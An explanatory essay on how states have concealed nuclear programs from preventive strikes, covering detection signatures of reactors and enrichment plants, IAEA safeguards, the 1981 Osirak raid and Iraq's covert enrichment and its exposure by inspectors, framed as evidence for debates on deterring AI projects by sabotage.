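# Hiding nuclear programs from preventive strikes, from Osirak to Fordow, and what the record implies for deterring AI projects by sabotage

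## What a secret nuclear program must hide and how it can be found

A preventive strike aims to stop a rival from gaining a capability later, unlike a pre-emptive strike, which aims to forestall an attack that seems imminent. States have repeatedly launched preventive strikes on nuclear programs. Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in Iraq in June 1981 and a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria in 2007. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed enrichment plants in Iran, which says its program is peaceful.

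States that fear such an attack can protect their work in several ways:

- *Secrecy* keeps a site's existence, location or purpose unknown.
- *Hardening* means burial, reinforcement or defenses, so that a site survives even if the attacker knows where it is.
- *Dispersal* spreads or duplicates the work over several sites, so that no single strike ends it.

Since 2025, some writers on AI policy have proposed that states deter one another from building superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) by threatening to sabotage the projects. Such a threat depends on finding the projects in time, and the nuclear cases provide more than four decades of evidence about similar searches.

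### Two routes to a bomb

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, in practice either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Making this material is the hardest step in building a bomb (Laughter, *Profile of World Uranium Enrichment Programs*, 2009). It is also the most visible step. Designing and assembling the weapon leaves far fewer traces and can take place in small buildings, according to *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress. Anyone looking for a secret program therefore looks mostly for the plants that make the material.

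Plutonium comes from reactors, where neutrons turn part of the fuel's uranium-238, the common form of uranium, into plutonium-239. Workers then dissolve the spent fuel and separate the plutonium chemically, which is called reprocessing. The fuel is so radioactive that they must do this by remote control behind heavy shielding. The Office of Technology Assessment's rule of thumb is that a reactor makes about one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat it produces. By that rule, a 30-megawatt reactor that runs 90 percent of the time makes about 10 kilograms a year.

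The uranium route needs no reactor. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. Power reactors mostly use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent, and weapons use about 90 percent. Engineers measure the work of enrichment in separative work units. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, producing 25 kilograms of 90 percent uranium takes a little under 5,000 units, while a year's fuel for one large power reactor takes more than 100,000. A plant big enough to fuel one such reactor could therefore make material for about 20 bombs a year, at 25 kilograms each. Going from 3 to 90 percent takes only about as much work as going from natural uranium to 3 percent, so a state with a stock of reactor fuel has already done roughly half the work of making weapons material.

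The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear work, defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material at which inspectors can no longer rule out the possibility of a bomb. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium enriched to 20 percent or more). These amounts allow for losses during manufacture. They are planning figures for inspectors, not critical masses, which are the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction.

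### The signatures of three kinds of plant

A signature is an observable trace of an activity, such as heat, power use, construction, purchases or particles. The size of a program's signature depends largely on how it makes its fissile material.

A production reactor must shed a great deal of heat. An electromagnetic separation plant uses machines called calutrons, in which large magnets bend a beam of uranium ions so that the lighter isotope follows a tighter curve and lands in a separate collector. A centrifuge plant spins uranium gas in cylinders at very high speed, which pushes the heavier isotope toward the wall. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers link many of them into a cascade to reach the level they want.

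The figures below for reactors, calutrons and centrifuge electricity use come from the Office of Technology Assessment. *Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant* gives the centrifuge floor area, and *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) gives the other centrifuge entries. Both electricity figures assume 4,000 separative work units a year, somewhat less than is needed to produce one significant quantity.

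| | Production reactor | Electromagnetic separation plant | Centrifuge plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | A reactor with cooling towers or a river outlet, plus a shielded reprocessing plant | Halls of large magnets; about 200 machines of the 1940s type to collect 25 kg of uranium-235 in a year | About 500 square meters for 1,000 machines; looks like ordinary industry |
| Power and heat | 40–50 megawatts of heat for at least one bomb's worth of plutonium a year | 10–15 megawatts of electricity | 50–100 kilowatts of electricity; about 160 watts per square meter |
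| Emissions | Krypton-85, a radioactive gas, from reprocessing; perhaps detectable at 10 kilometers or more | Uranium traces in soil, water or samples from the site | Very little; undetectable beyond a few kilometers |

The number of calutrons follows from wartime American experience. Each machine of the main type collected about a third of a gram of uranium-235 a day and drew more than 50 kilowatts. Its product was only about 20 percent enriched, so making weapons-grade material took a further stage of enrichment.

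On these figures, the reactor is the easiest of the three to find. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that overhead infrared sensors should easily detect an undeclared reactor of 40 to 50 megawatts if it stood above ground and away from heavy industry. But a reactor has no heat signature until it starts up. Before then, observers can look only for the construction work, the purchases and the people involved.

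Calutrons are an intermediate case. They use at least a hundred times as much electricity as centrifuges for the same work, but according to the study, their heat would probably be detectable only at a fairly large scale, perhaps in a plant making enough material for ten bombs a year. Heat alone cannot distinguish an enrichment hall from another kind of factory, and it is most useful for telling when a known plant starts and stops. By the 1980s, industry had long since abandoned calutrons as inefficient, but they relied on familiar equipment that export controls hardly covered, and Iraq chose them for its secret program that decade.

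A state may also buy specialized steel or large vacuum systems abroad, its physicists may suddenly stop publishing, or guards may appear around an industrial site for no obvious reason. Most of these signs have an innocent explanation, so analysts have to piece several together.

### Why the centrifuge made secrecy easier

For much of the Cold War, the leading enrichment method was gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers in turn and requires enormous plants. In a 2025 lecture at MIT, Kemp, a nuclear engineer and one of Wood's co-authors, said the American K-25 plant was a single 44-acre building that employed 12,000 people and could make material for about 20 weapons a year. He said roughly 2,500 centrifuges can now do the same work in a hall the size of a high school gymnasium, using as much electricity as an office building.

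That comparison assumes efficient centrifuges. A modern European centrifuge performs about 40 separative work units a year, so 2,500 of them supply the 100,000 units that 20 bombs require. The early Pakistani model, which matters more for the history of proliferation, performs only 1 to 3. The same gymnasium full of those would produce enough material for roughly one bomb a year (0.5 to 1.5), which may be plenty for a state that wants a first weapon.

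Centrifuges also leak very little. Most of the pipes run below atmospheric pressure, so a crack lets air in but hardly any uranium out. Wood and colleagues conclude that detecting a covert centrifuge plant is impractical unless its location is already known. Satellite images have the same limitation, since analysts need other information about the rough location to pick out one small industrial building among thousands. The Office of Technology Assessment was more hopeful in a 1995 paper on environmental sampling, which it expected to significantly improve the chances of locating undeclared sites. The two judgments are compatible because the 1995 paper covered illicit nuclear work in general, including reprocessing, which releases far more than centrifuges do. Even so, the office expected sampling to help more at sites inspectors already knew about.

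Centrifuge technology spread from the Netherlands to Pakistan after the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan copied designs from Urenco, a European enrichment company. Khan later sold parts and blueprints to Iran and Libya. Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly all states could now develop a basic centrifuge without foreign help or controlled materials. He bases this on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on formerly secret American and British government studies. If he is right, watching suppliers will catch fewer programs than it used to.

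The detection record he presented in the lecture is poor. US intelligence missed China's centrifuge program for about 21 years and did not officially conclude that the Soviet Union had centrifuges until 34 years after the first Soviet plant. Libya's program went unnoticed for 16 years, and North Korea itself revealed its program after about 26 years. Developing a usable centrifuge took about two years on average. In Australia, the slowest case, a team of at most six people took about six years.

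These numbers probably overstate the difficulty for an attacker. Some of the delays include years of laboratory tinkering, when there was no plant to find or bomb. Libya's program moved so slowly that it generated few contacts for anyone to notice. In the Soviet case, some analysts did suspect the switch to centrifuges, but the wider intelligence community did not believe it, so the failure was more one of judgment than of sensors. The list is better evidence of how programs are discovered. According to Kemp, American agencies learned of Iran's program around 1991 because they were already watching people who worked in it and in Pakistan's.

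The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a full-scale nuclear program run covertly and without outside expertise can cost a state 10 to 50 times as much as a minimal program run largely in the open or with foreign help. In the same study, it concluded from the cases of Iraq and South Africa that a determined state could hide the size and details of its program, but not all evidence that the program existed.

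### What a state had to tell inspectors

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires its members, apart from the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, to place all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. Under these safeguards, inspectors check that the material stays in peaceful use by comparing a plant's records with their own measurements and by using seals and cameras.

The duty formally covered everything, but before 1991 the IAEA concentrated on material that states had declared, at sites they had declared. The treaty gave inspectors no "hunting license", in the Office of Technology Assessment's phrase, to verify that a country had no other plants. The IAEA could ask for a special inspection of a suspect site, but as late as 1993 it had carried out none at an undeclared facility outside Iraq, and North Korea had refused one that year. A state therefore ran a real risk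 of getting caught if it diverted material from a declared reactor, but if it built a separate, secret set of plants, it mostly had to worry about foreign intelligence services. The discovery of Iraq's program led to reforms, including a 1997 protocol that gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it.

The timing of declarations left another gap. The original rule normally required a state to report a new plant no later than 180 days before nuclear material first arrived there (Gerami and Acton 2009, *What Else Is Iran Hiding?*), so a state could spend years building one in secret without breaking the rules. The revised rule requires a report as soon as the state decides to build a plant or authorize its construction. Iran and the IAEA later disagreed over which version bound Iran.

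The choice of rule also determines which sites count as undeclared. The IAEA defines an undeclared site as a facility, finished or under construction, that a state had a duty to report and did not. A half-built enrichment plant could therefore be secret under the 180-day rule without being undeclared. Under the later rule, keeping it secret is itself a violation, and a rival government that finds the plant can take the matter to the IAEA long before any uranium arrives.

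### The attacker's four questions

A government considering a preventive strike has to work out whether the program exists, where it is, what it is for, and how much time is left.

Evidence that a program exists often comes from purchases, intercepted messages or a human source, such as a spy, defector, dissident or other insider. Even strong evidence of this kind may be of little use to an air force, which needs a location. Once someone supplies a rough location, satellite images and environmental samples become much more informative. Dispersal makes locating a program harder, because the attacker must find every site that matters and can never be sure it has. The Federation of American Scientists' *Figuring Out Fordow* raised the possibility that Iran had other, undiscovered sites, because the Fordow plant seemed too small to make sense alone.

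A plant's purpose is also hard to determine, because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Analysts look at whether the plant is too small to fuel a power station, whether it sits on a military base and whether the state tried to hide it. This evidence is circumstantial, and a state that fears attack has a reason to hide or bury even a peaceful plant. When the IAEA maps the routes by which a country could acquire weapons material, it does not judge whether the government intends to follow one.

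For time, the agency does publish estimates. They cover only the conversion of material into finished metal parts for a weapon, and assume that the necessary plants and all the non-nuclear components are ready:

- 7 to 10 days from plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal
- 1 to 3 weeks from their pure compounds, such as oxides, or from unirradiated mixtures and scrap
- 1 to 3 months from irradiated fuel that contains them
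- 3 to 12 months from low-enriched uranium

Centrifuges also shorten the earlier stages. Wood and colleagues note that operators can feed low-enriched uranium back through a cascade and begin producing weapons-grade material within days, whereas a diffusion plant needs months or longer to settle at a new enrichment level.

Waiting usually gives an attacker better evidence of a plant's location and purpose, since a working plant is easier to recognize than a building site. But it also gives the state time to harden the plant and accumulate material, and the state can move 25 kilograms of uranium-235 out of the plant before the bombers arrive.

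## Iraq, 1981–1991: secret enrichment after the raid on Osirak

Osirak was a French-built research reactor at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear center, just outside Baghdad. Iraq had first asked France for a gas-graphite reactor, which could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused but agreed in 1975 to supply a less productive type called Osiris, according to *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005). The name Osirak combined "Osiris" and "Iraq". Iraq said the reactor was for peaceful research, but in September 1975 Saddam Hussein, then vice president, publicly called the purchase the first real step toward an Arab atomic weapon.

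The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. Its fuel was 93 percent uranium-235, which left little uranium-238 for the neutrons to convert. The operators would have had to load natural uranium into spare positions in the core or surround the core with a blanket of it. Estimates of how much plutonium they could have made this way differed widely. The CIA's figures below come from *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), and Reiter collected the others.

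| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year |
|---|---|
| CIA, with natural uranium in spare core positions | about 1 kg |
| Iraqi scientists, late 1979 | about 2 kg |
| French | about 4 kg |
| Israeli | about 8 kg |
| CIA, with a blanket around the core | up to 10 kg |
| Jeremy Tamsett, who defended the raid in a 2004 article | 25 kg |

Tamsett's figure matches the rule of one gram per megawatt per day, applied to a 70-megawatt reactor that never shuts down. That rule suits reactors fueled with natural uranium, and Osirak was not one. Reiter also notes that equipment attached to the core would have limited Osirak to 40 megawatts.

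Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the reactor came under IAEA safeguards. Inspectors would have visited every two to four weeks. French technicians, whom Iraq had agreed to admit until 1989, were there continuously and filed daily reports. Reiter cites an estimate that diverting enough plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool some 1,200 times. A uranium blanket to breed plutonium would also have made the reactor burn more fuel, probably six core loads instead of three or four. The CIA's analysts thought France could not have missed such a large order.

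France took a further precaution that it hid from Iraq. In July 1980 a French official told American diplomats that France was irradiating the enriched fuel before shipping it, which made it unusable in weapons as delivered. *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear* (Daragahi, 2021) describes the declassified diplomatic cable that reported this.

Critics of safeguards pointed to gaps. Iraq kept IAEA inspectors out for a few months after an Iranian air raid in 1980, and in January 1981 it imposed a wartime blackout that would have made cameras useless. It also had Italian-built hot cells, shielded rooms where workers could have separated plutonium, and the critics argued that Iraq could bar inspectors from them. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed while inspectors were kept out in 1980 and had access to the fuel, and that the IAEA later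 accounted for all of it. His argument relies heavily on the French presence, and therefore on France remaining willing to report what it saw.

### The raid and its legal reception

Israel had tried for years to stop the project by other means. It lobbied France and the United States, and in spring 1979 it bombed the reactor core while it awaited shipment at a French port. The attack damaged but did not destroy the core, according to Fields (2025), *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*. The Iranian raid in September 1980 hit only secondary buildings at Tuwaitha.

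On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s bombed Osirak in less than two minutes, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. The reactor had not yet started up. According to the CIA's 1983 assessment, the bombs destroyed the containment vessel and the control room beside it, but many components below ground suffered little or no damage. Iraq also kept its highly enriched fuel. The CIA judged that the raid had prevented Iraq from diverting that fuel until it rebuilt the reactor, but in 1990 Iraq tried to divert the fuel without rebuilding the reactor.

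Israel justified the attack as self-defense. Its government announced that reliable sources had shown the reactor was meant to produce atomic bombs for use against Israel (the statement is reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *Menachem Begin Administration* (1981)). Defenders also called the raid pre-emptive and therefore lawful, although the bombs Israel feared were still years away. Daragahi reports that American officials asked Israel for specific intelligence of weapons work at the site and received only vague worst-case scenarios.

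Few governments accepted the Israeli argument. On 19 June the UN Security Council condemned the attack as a violation of the UN Charter, said that Iraq deserved compensation, and called on Israel to place its nuclear program under IAEA safeguards. The IAEA's annual conference suspended technical assistance to Israel in September, and in November the General Assembly called the raid a premeditated act of aggression. The United States suspended deliveries of F-16s, which Israel could lawfully use only in self-defense, but resumed them within months. According to the US National Security Archive's history in Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021), Israel suffered few lasting consequences. Prime Minister Menachem Begin turned the decision into a standing policy, the Begin Doctrine, under which Israel would not let a hostile neighbor build a reactor that threatened Israel's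 survival.

On 17 August 1981 the US State Department's intelligence branch judged that the bombing had limited Iraq's access to material and technical help, temporarily setting back a research program that "aimed for a weapons option". It added that the raid might have increased Iraq's interest in eventually acquiring nuclear weapons. Historians later argued over these two effects. Daragahi credits the analysts with predicting Iraq's long effort to evade inspectors, but the sentences he quotes are more cautious than that.

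### From an imported reactor to homemade enrichment

In September 1981 Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, whom he had imprisoned in 1979 on suspicion of collaborating with the opposition. According to Reiter, who draws on Jafar's memoir, Saddam told him that Iraq needed a deterrent against Israel and would build it in secret. Jafar persuaded him to keep Iraq in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, since leaving would look like an admission. IAEA inspectors could then confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the new work went on elsewhere.

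Albright (1997), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, reconstructed that work from Iraqi documents, interviews and his own part in the inspections. Iraq first tried to buy a replacement reactor, but nobody would sell one. It then began secretly designing a 40-megawatt heavy-water reactor, but the project had low priority in the late 1980s and never got beyond theoretical studies.

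Enrichment became the main route. In the second half of 1981 Iraqi scientists compared the available methods and chose electromagnetic separation, with gaseous diffusion as the second choice. They thought centrifuges too difficult. Apart from the weak export controls on its equipment, electromagnetic separation had several attractions for them:

- The United States had declassified much of its wartime technology, so the method was well documented.
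- The machines are large but stand still, which suited engineers with little experience of high-speed rotating parts.
- Each separator works independently, so a breakdown in one does not stop the others.

The scientists also knew that the method was expensive, needed many workers and wasted uranium. They aimed to build units that could each produce 15 kilograms of 93 percent enriched uranium a year.

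Laboratory work at Tuwaitha lasted from 1982 to 1987, and the first machine separated uranium in January 1986. In April 1987 Iraq hired a Yugoslav firm to build a production site at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, for about $110 million, and set aside another $55 million for chemical buildings and the power supply. The plan called for 70 large separators to enrich uranium to about 18 percent and 20 smaller ones to take it to weapons grade. Iraq buried the power lines to hide how much electricity the site used.

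In late 1987 the government decided to build a duplicate plant at Ash Sharqat, about 200 kilometers northwest of Baghdad. Albright sees this as insurance against losing one plant. Only Iraqis worked on Ash Sharqat, so no foreign contractor knew about it.

Iraq at first planned to equip both plants at about the same time. By early 1990 it had decided to finish Tarmiya first, because Ash Sharqat was isolated and short of housing, and Iraq could not train staff for both sites at once. When the coalition bombed Ash Sharqat in 1991, the plant was 80 to 90 percent built but contained no separators. Iraq had therefore spent money and tied up construction crews for three years without getting a working backup plant.

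In August 1987 the gaseous diffusion group, under Mahdi Obeidi, left Tuwaitha for Rashidiya, on the northern edge of Baghdad, and turned to centrifuges. Inspectors attributed the move mainly to a clash between Obeidi and Jafar, and to the group's belief that electromagnetic separation was going too slowly. Obeidi's new patron was Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, who ran military industry. Kamel's contacts led the group to German businessmen who already supplied Iraq's conventional arms and missile factories, and who brought in German centrifuge experts. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge, equipment to make more, and plans for a plant of 1,000 that was to produce 10 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year.

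In 1988, Iraq formally decided to build a nuclear weapon, expecting to produce its own enriched uranium within a few years. It wanted the first weapon by the summer of 1991.

### Cover names and split procurement

The organizations had names that revealed little about their work. Jafar's enrichment office was called the Office of Studies and Development, and Obeidi's became the Engineering Design Center. The weapons program later operated as Petrochemical Project 3. Reiter reports that the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, taught Iraq how to disguise and disperse industrial facilities.

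Iraq made its purchases through several separate channels. The Yugoslav firm worked under a construction contract, while the centrifuge group bought through Kamel's arms suppliers. Iraq's general intelligence service, the Mukhabarat, was also involved, which Iraq denied until inspectors produced copies of its own documents, according to the IAEA findings in United Nations (1997). Iraq also mined uranium at home and imported it from Brazil, Portugal and Niger, creating a supply separate from the material that inspectors counted.

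No single supplier needed to know what the equipment was for. But Iraq also wanted low-enriched uranium, which would have raised Tarmiya's output to perhaps 40 to 50 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year. It searched abroad for a supply outside safeguards and found none. According to the IAEA, Iraq developed a chemical enrichment process at Tuwaitha to make its own, but the process had not reached the pilot stage by 1991.

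### How large the program was and what it produced

Reiter writes that after the raid the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. He takes these figures from Jafar's memoir and from a 2003 television interview with Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear official. Kamel called Hamza a professional liar, and Albright, who once wrote an article with Hamza, came to think that he exaggerated his experience.

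The staff figure has some independent support, because the CIA told Congress in 1993 that Iraq probably still had more than 7,000 nuclear scientists and technicians. The budget figure is less certain. Albright puts the cost of Iraq's work on at least five enrichment methods at more than $1 billion. Adding weapon design and other work would still leave the total far below $10 billion.

Production figures are firmer, because inspectors seized monthly progress reports and could compare them with Iraq's declarations. Between 1988 and the end of 1990, the machines at Tuwaitha produced about 640 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 7.2 percent. Iraq had installed only eight of Tarmiya's large separators by January 1991, and they produced about 685 grams at an average of 4 percent. In total, this material contained less than 75 grams of uranium-235, about a third of one percent of a significant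 quantity.

The separators broke down constantly. In their best month, November 1990, the eight machines at Tarmiya produced about 5 percent of their intended output. Only about 7 grams of the uranium Iraq enriched qualified as highly enriched, and Hamza told Albright that the staff had made it partly to quiet critics of Jafar's program.

Albright estimates that Tarmiya could not have produced its first 15 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium before mid-1993 from natural uranium, or before 1992 if Iraq had found low-enriched uranium to use instead. He thinks a further delay of at least a year or two was likely. The centrifuges were also a few years from producing enough for a bomb.

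In August 1990, just after invading Kuwait, Iraq therefore tried a faster route to a bomb. Its leaders ordered scientists to extract the highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel under IAEA safeguards and build one bomb within six months. The work was several months behind schedule when coalition bombing stopped it in January 1991, and the scientists would probably not have finished before the summer or the end of that year.

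### What other governments knew by January 1991

The CIA's analysts wrote in June 1983 that they saw "no identifiable nuclear weapon program" in Iraq. They expected Iraq to produce no bomb material of its own before the 1990s unless it got significant new foreign help, and thought that even then production would depend on a foreign reactor. They were about right on timing, but they were looking for plutonium. The declassified text discusses only one enrichment method, laser separation, and Jafar's team had by then been working on electromagnetic separation for more than a year. The analysts also noticed that Iraq was paying more attention to secrecy, and that Saddam had publicly asked other countries to help the Arabs acquire nuclear weapons as a deterrent to Israel.

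By 1989 Israel had partly accurate information about Iraq's program. In March, the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989) relayed a *Washington Post* report in which Israeli sources said Iraq was running a crash program to build a warhead within two years, using about 25 pounds of enriched uranium left over from Osirak. The schedule was close to Iraq's real one, but the sources were wrong about the material. Iraq was then relying on new enrichment plants and did not order the diversion of its reactor fuel until 1990.

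When the air war began, the coalition's target list contained two nuclear sites, according to the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993). Inspectors later found more than twenty, sixteen of which they described as main facilities. Coalition aircraft hit several sites that had not been on the initial list, including Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat. They never attacked Furat, because planners mistook it for a general industrial plant, as a Pentagon spokesman acknowledged in the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Nuclear Site Never Hit, U.S. Says* (1991).

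The attackers also did not always understand what was in the buildings they bombed. The New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (September 1991) listed parts of the program that had been unknown before the war, including equipment for making calutrons and machine tools for making centrifuges. Inspectors took years to piece the program together, with the help of seized documents and a defector.

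The raid itself may be part of the explanation. Braut-Hegghammer, a scholar of the Iraqi program, argues in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* that strikes can create a false sense of security abroad while driving the work underground. Reiter adds that Iraq used the ruins of Osirak to suggest that its nuclear projects were over.

### Did the raid delay an Iraqi bomb?

Iraq had no bomb in 1991. Historians and strategists disagree about whether it would have had one if Israel had left the reactor alone.

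Ephraim Kam, an Israeli strategic analyst, argues that without the raid Iraq would probably have had a bomb before it invaded Kuwait. Tamsett similarly argues that losing Osirak forced Iraq to abandon plutonium for enrichment, which it could not master in time. Ford (2005) takes a middle position in *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, arguing that the strike gained Israel at least five to ten years but may also have reinforced Iraq's desire for nuclear weapons.

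Reiter denies that the raid caused a substantial delay and thinks it may have accelerated the program. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer 2011) argues that the attack triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route.

Kam's claim requires that Iraq would have had enough plutonium by August 1990. The reactor's low output, which Reiter emphasizes, does not rule this out. If Osirak had run at full power from early 1982, it would have produced about 8 kilograms by then, or one significant quantity, even at the CIA's estimate of 1 kilogram a year. At the French or Israeli estimate, it would have produced several times as much.

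The larger difficulty is that Iraq would have had to continue the diversion for years, either without the French or the IAEA noticing or after they had noticed. France could have stopped supplying fuel once it detected the diversion. It had also developed a reactor fuel enriched to only 7 percent, which was less suitable for making plutonium, and by the end of 1981 it had decided to supply only this fuel to a rebuilt Osirak. Reiter thinks France might have insisted on this fuel even without the raid, though he cannot prove it.

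The crash program of 1990 gives the raid's defenders a better argument than the one they usually make. It showed that Saddam was willing to seize safeguarded material once he thought the stakes were high enough, whatever inspectors reported. With a working Osirak, he might have had more material to seize. But he ordered the program after invading Kuwait, so it supports the claim that Iraq would have been more dangerous in 1991 without the raid, but not the claim that it would have had a bomb before the invasion.

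Iraq would also have needed a weapon design. By 1991 its scientists had not fully solved the problems of the explosive lenses that compress the core or of the neutron source that starts the chain reaction. They would have faced these problems with plutonium too. A smaller program without Jafar would have been unlikely to solve them sooner, so Kam's counterfactual also depends on Iraq expanding the effort without the raid to provoke it.

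The critics need to show that Iraq's weapons effort would have continued to lack direction without the raid. The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War* summarizes Braut-Hegghammer's finding that political support for a weapons option before the raid was "inconsistent at best". Braut-Hegghammer believes that Iraq wanted Osirak for the know-how it would need to run a more productive reactor outside safeguards.

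But Albright reports that Iraqi scientists were evaluating enrichment before the raid, and that related work had begun in the 1970s. Reiter himself writes that in December 1979 Saddam ordered them to build a weapon, which fits badly with the claim that no weapons program existed. His source for the order is Hamza's memoir. Iraq would also have been at war with Iran and afraid of Israel's nuclear arsenal whether or not Israel bombed the reactor.

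The Iraqi scientists mostly support the critics:

- Jafar told inspectors that the attack was a good catalyst for enrichment, and that the program could not have gone ahead without it. Arms Control Wonk's *Iraq Nuclear Scientist Publishes Memoir* (2005) reports that his memoir also dates the quest for a bomb to the raid.
- Imad Khadduri, another scientist in the program, says in the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Israeli Attack on Iraqi Nuclear Facility *Began* Weapons Program* that he and his colleagues did not trust Saddam with a bomb and refused to work on one until Israel attacked.
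- Obeidi doubted that Osirak could have produced bomb material quickly.
- Hamza has argued both ways. He called the raid an Israeli mistake and said it was difficult to cheat with that reactor, but has also said that Iraq would have had a weapon by 1990 without the attack.

These men had reasons to present their earlier work as innocent, and they gave nearly all of this testimony after the program was exposed. Saddam's 1975 speech also makes it hard to believe that nobody in power had a bomb in mind. The sequence of events is better evidence than the recollections. Within months of the raid, Saddam had freed Jafar, and Iraq had compared enrichment methods and formally decided to produce highly enriched uranium.

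Braut-Hegghammer's mixed verdict fits this evidence best. The raid seems to have greatly strengthened Iraq's commitment to a bomb, but that did not mean faster progress, as the 75 grams of uranium-235 show. Reiter's suggestion that the raid accelerated the program depends on what Iraq would have produced later in the 1990s. He cites an estimate by Albright that, without the war, the two enrichment programs could have supplied enough uranium for two bombs by 1995 and three more a year by 1997. Given how badly the separators were running, those dates may be too early. Even so, Iraq would have made the material at undeclared sites, with no French technicians to report it.

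## Iraq, 1991–2003: defectors, seized documents and false reports

In April 1991, the UN Security Council set the terms of the Gulf War ceasefire in Resolution 687. Iraq had to declare its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs and its longer-range missiles, and let inspectors destroy or remove them. The Council would consider lifting the economic sanctions it had imposed in 1990 only after Iraq had done this. The IAEA ran the nuclear inspections, while a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the other weapons. The inspectors had the formal right to go anywhere in Iraq.

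Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, decided how Iraq would respond. The scientists advised him to admit everything, arguing that nobody could hide programs with thousands of employees, but he told them to declare only what foreign governments already knew. Braut-Hegghammer (2023) described the debate in a lecture based on captured Iraqi records and the private papers of scientists and officials.

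The approach worked for a few weeks. When the first nuclear team arrived in May, Iraqi staff helped it verify the declared reactor fuel and showed it the farmland pits where they had buried some of it during the bombing (IAEA 1992).

### The engineer, the trucks and the documents

The coalition had already bombed the calutron plant at Tarmiya without knowing what it was. Davis and Kay, who both served on the inspection teams, describe how this happened in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992). Analysts had listed the site as a possible centrifuge plant or missile factory. Early in the war, an American plane diverted from another mission hit the largest building with a few rockets, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out of it. This convinced planners that Tarmiya was important, so the coalition destroyed it, along with identical buildings at Ash Sharqat.

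The first inspectors at the site ruled out both centrifuges and missiles. The main hall measured about 80 by 120 meters, and next to it stood about 130 one-megawatt transformers, which could supply far more power than centrifuges would need. While the team was in Iraq, an Iraqi electrical engineer fled the country and said he had worked on a huge electromagnetic separation project. American analysts had discounted calutrons, the machines used for such separation, as slow and inefficient, according to The New York Times, and some experts still found the idea hard to believe after inspectors had begun to confirm it. Imagery had shown where the buildings were, the engineer explained what they were for, and inspectors could check his account against the transformers.

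In May and June, surveillance detected Iraqis repeatedly burying, digging up and moving large round objects that might be magnet parts. On 23 June inspectors tried to enter a military base at Abu Ghraib where they had seen crates through the fence. Iraq kept them out for three days and then showed them an empty site.

Until then, inspectors had always given at least six hours' notice. On 28 June they arrived unannounced at a military transport compound near Fallujah. The guards refused to let them in but allowed some of them to climb a water tower, from which they saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. Others drove around the compound and photographed the convoy. Iraqi security men fired at them, then stopped and searched them, but the inspectors kept the film. Iraq later assembled a substitute convoy, and the inspectors spent two days documenting that it did not carry what they had photographed.

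The photographs showed magnet parts for calutrons. Iraq might have explained away a building or a power line, but it could not explain away these parts. It soon declared its enrichment work and helped inspectors recover the equipment from the desert. But enrichment can serve a civilian program, and Iraq still denied that it had tried to design a weapon.

Documents settled that question. On 23 September Kay led a team of 45 into a design center in Baghdad, where they found calculations for an implosion bomb and reports on experiments with explosive lenses. The next day they found the weapons program's personnel and purchasing records in buildings across the street from the hotels where inspectors had been staying for months. Iraqi forces held the team in the parking lot for four days, during which inspectors read some of the papers to headquarters by telephone. The standoff ended when the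 two sides agreed that both could have copies. About 70,000 pages eventually reached Vienna.

The papers identified people and suppliers, and tied the weapons program to Al Atheer, a site inspectors had already visited but could say only looked suitable for making bomb components. Iraq then admitted under pressure that it had done weapons work there, but Obeidi, who ran the centrifuge program, later recalled that Saddam let inspectors demolish the site rather than fully explain its purpose.

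These successes depended on outside intelligence about where to look. Before the war, the IAEA's directors had refused on principle to work with intelligence agencies. Davis and Kay think the IAEA would probably have rejected such information if a government had offered it.

### What Hussein Kamel's defection added

Kamel fled to Jordan in August 1995 after quarreling with other members of Saddam's family. His former colleagues did not know what he would reveal, so they hurried to make their own disclosures first. They had threatened to stop cooperating with the inspectors at the end of the month. They withdrew that threat, invited the inspectors back to Baghdad and blamed Kamel for hiding information from everyone, including the rest of the government.

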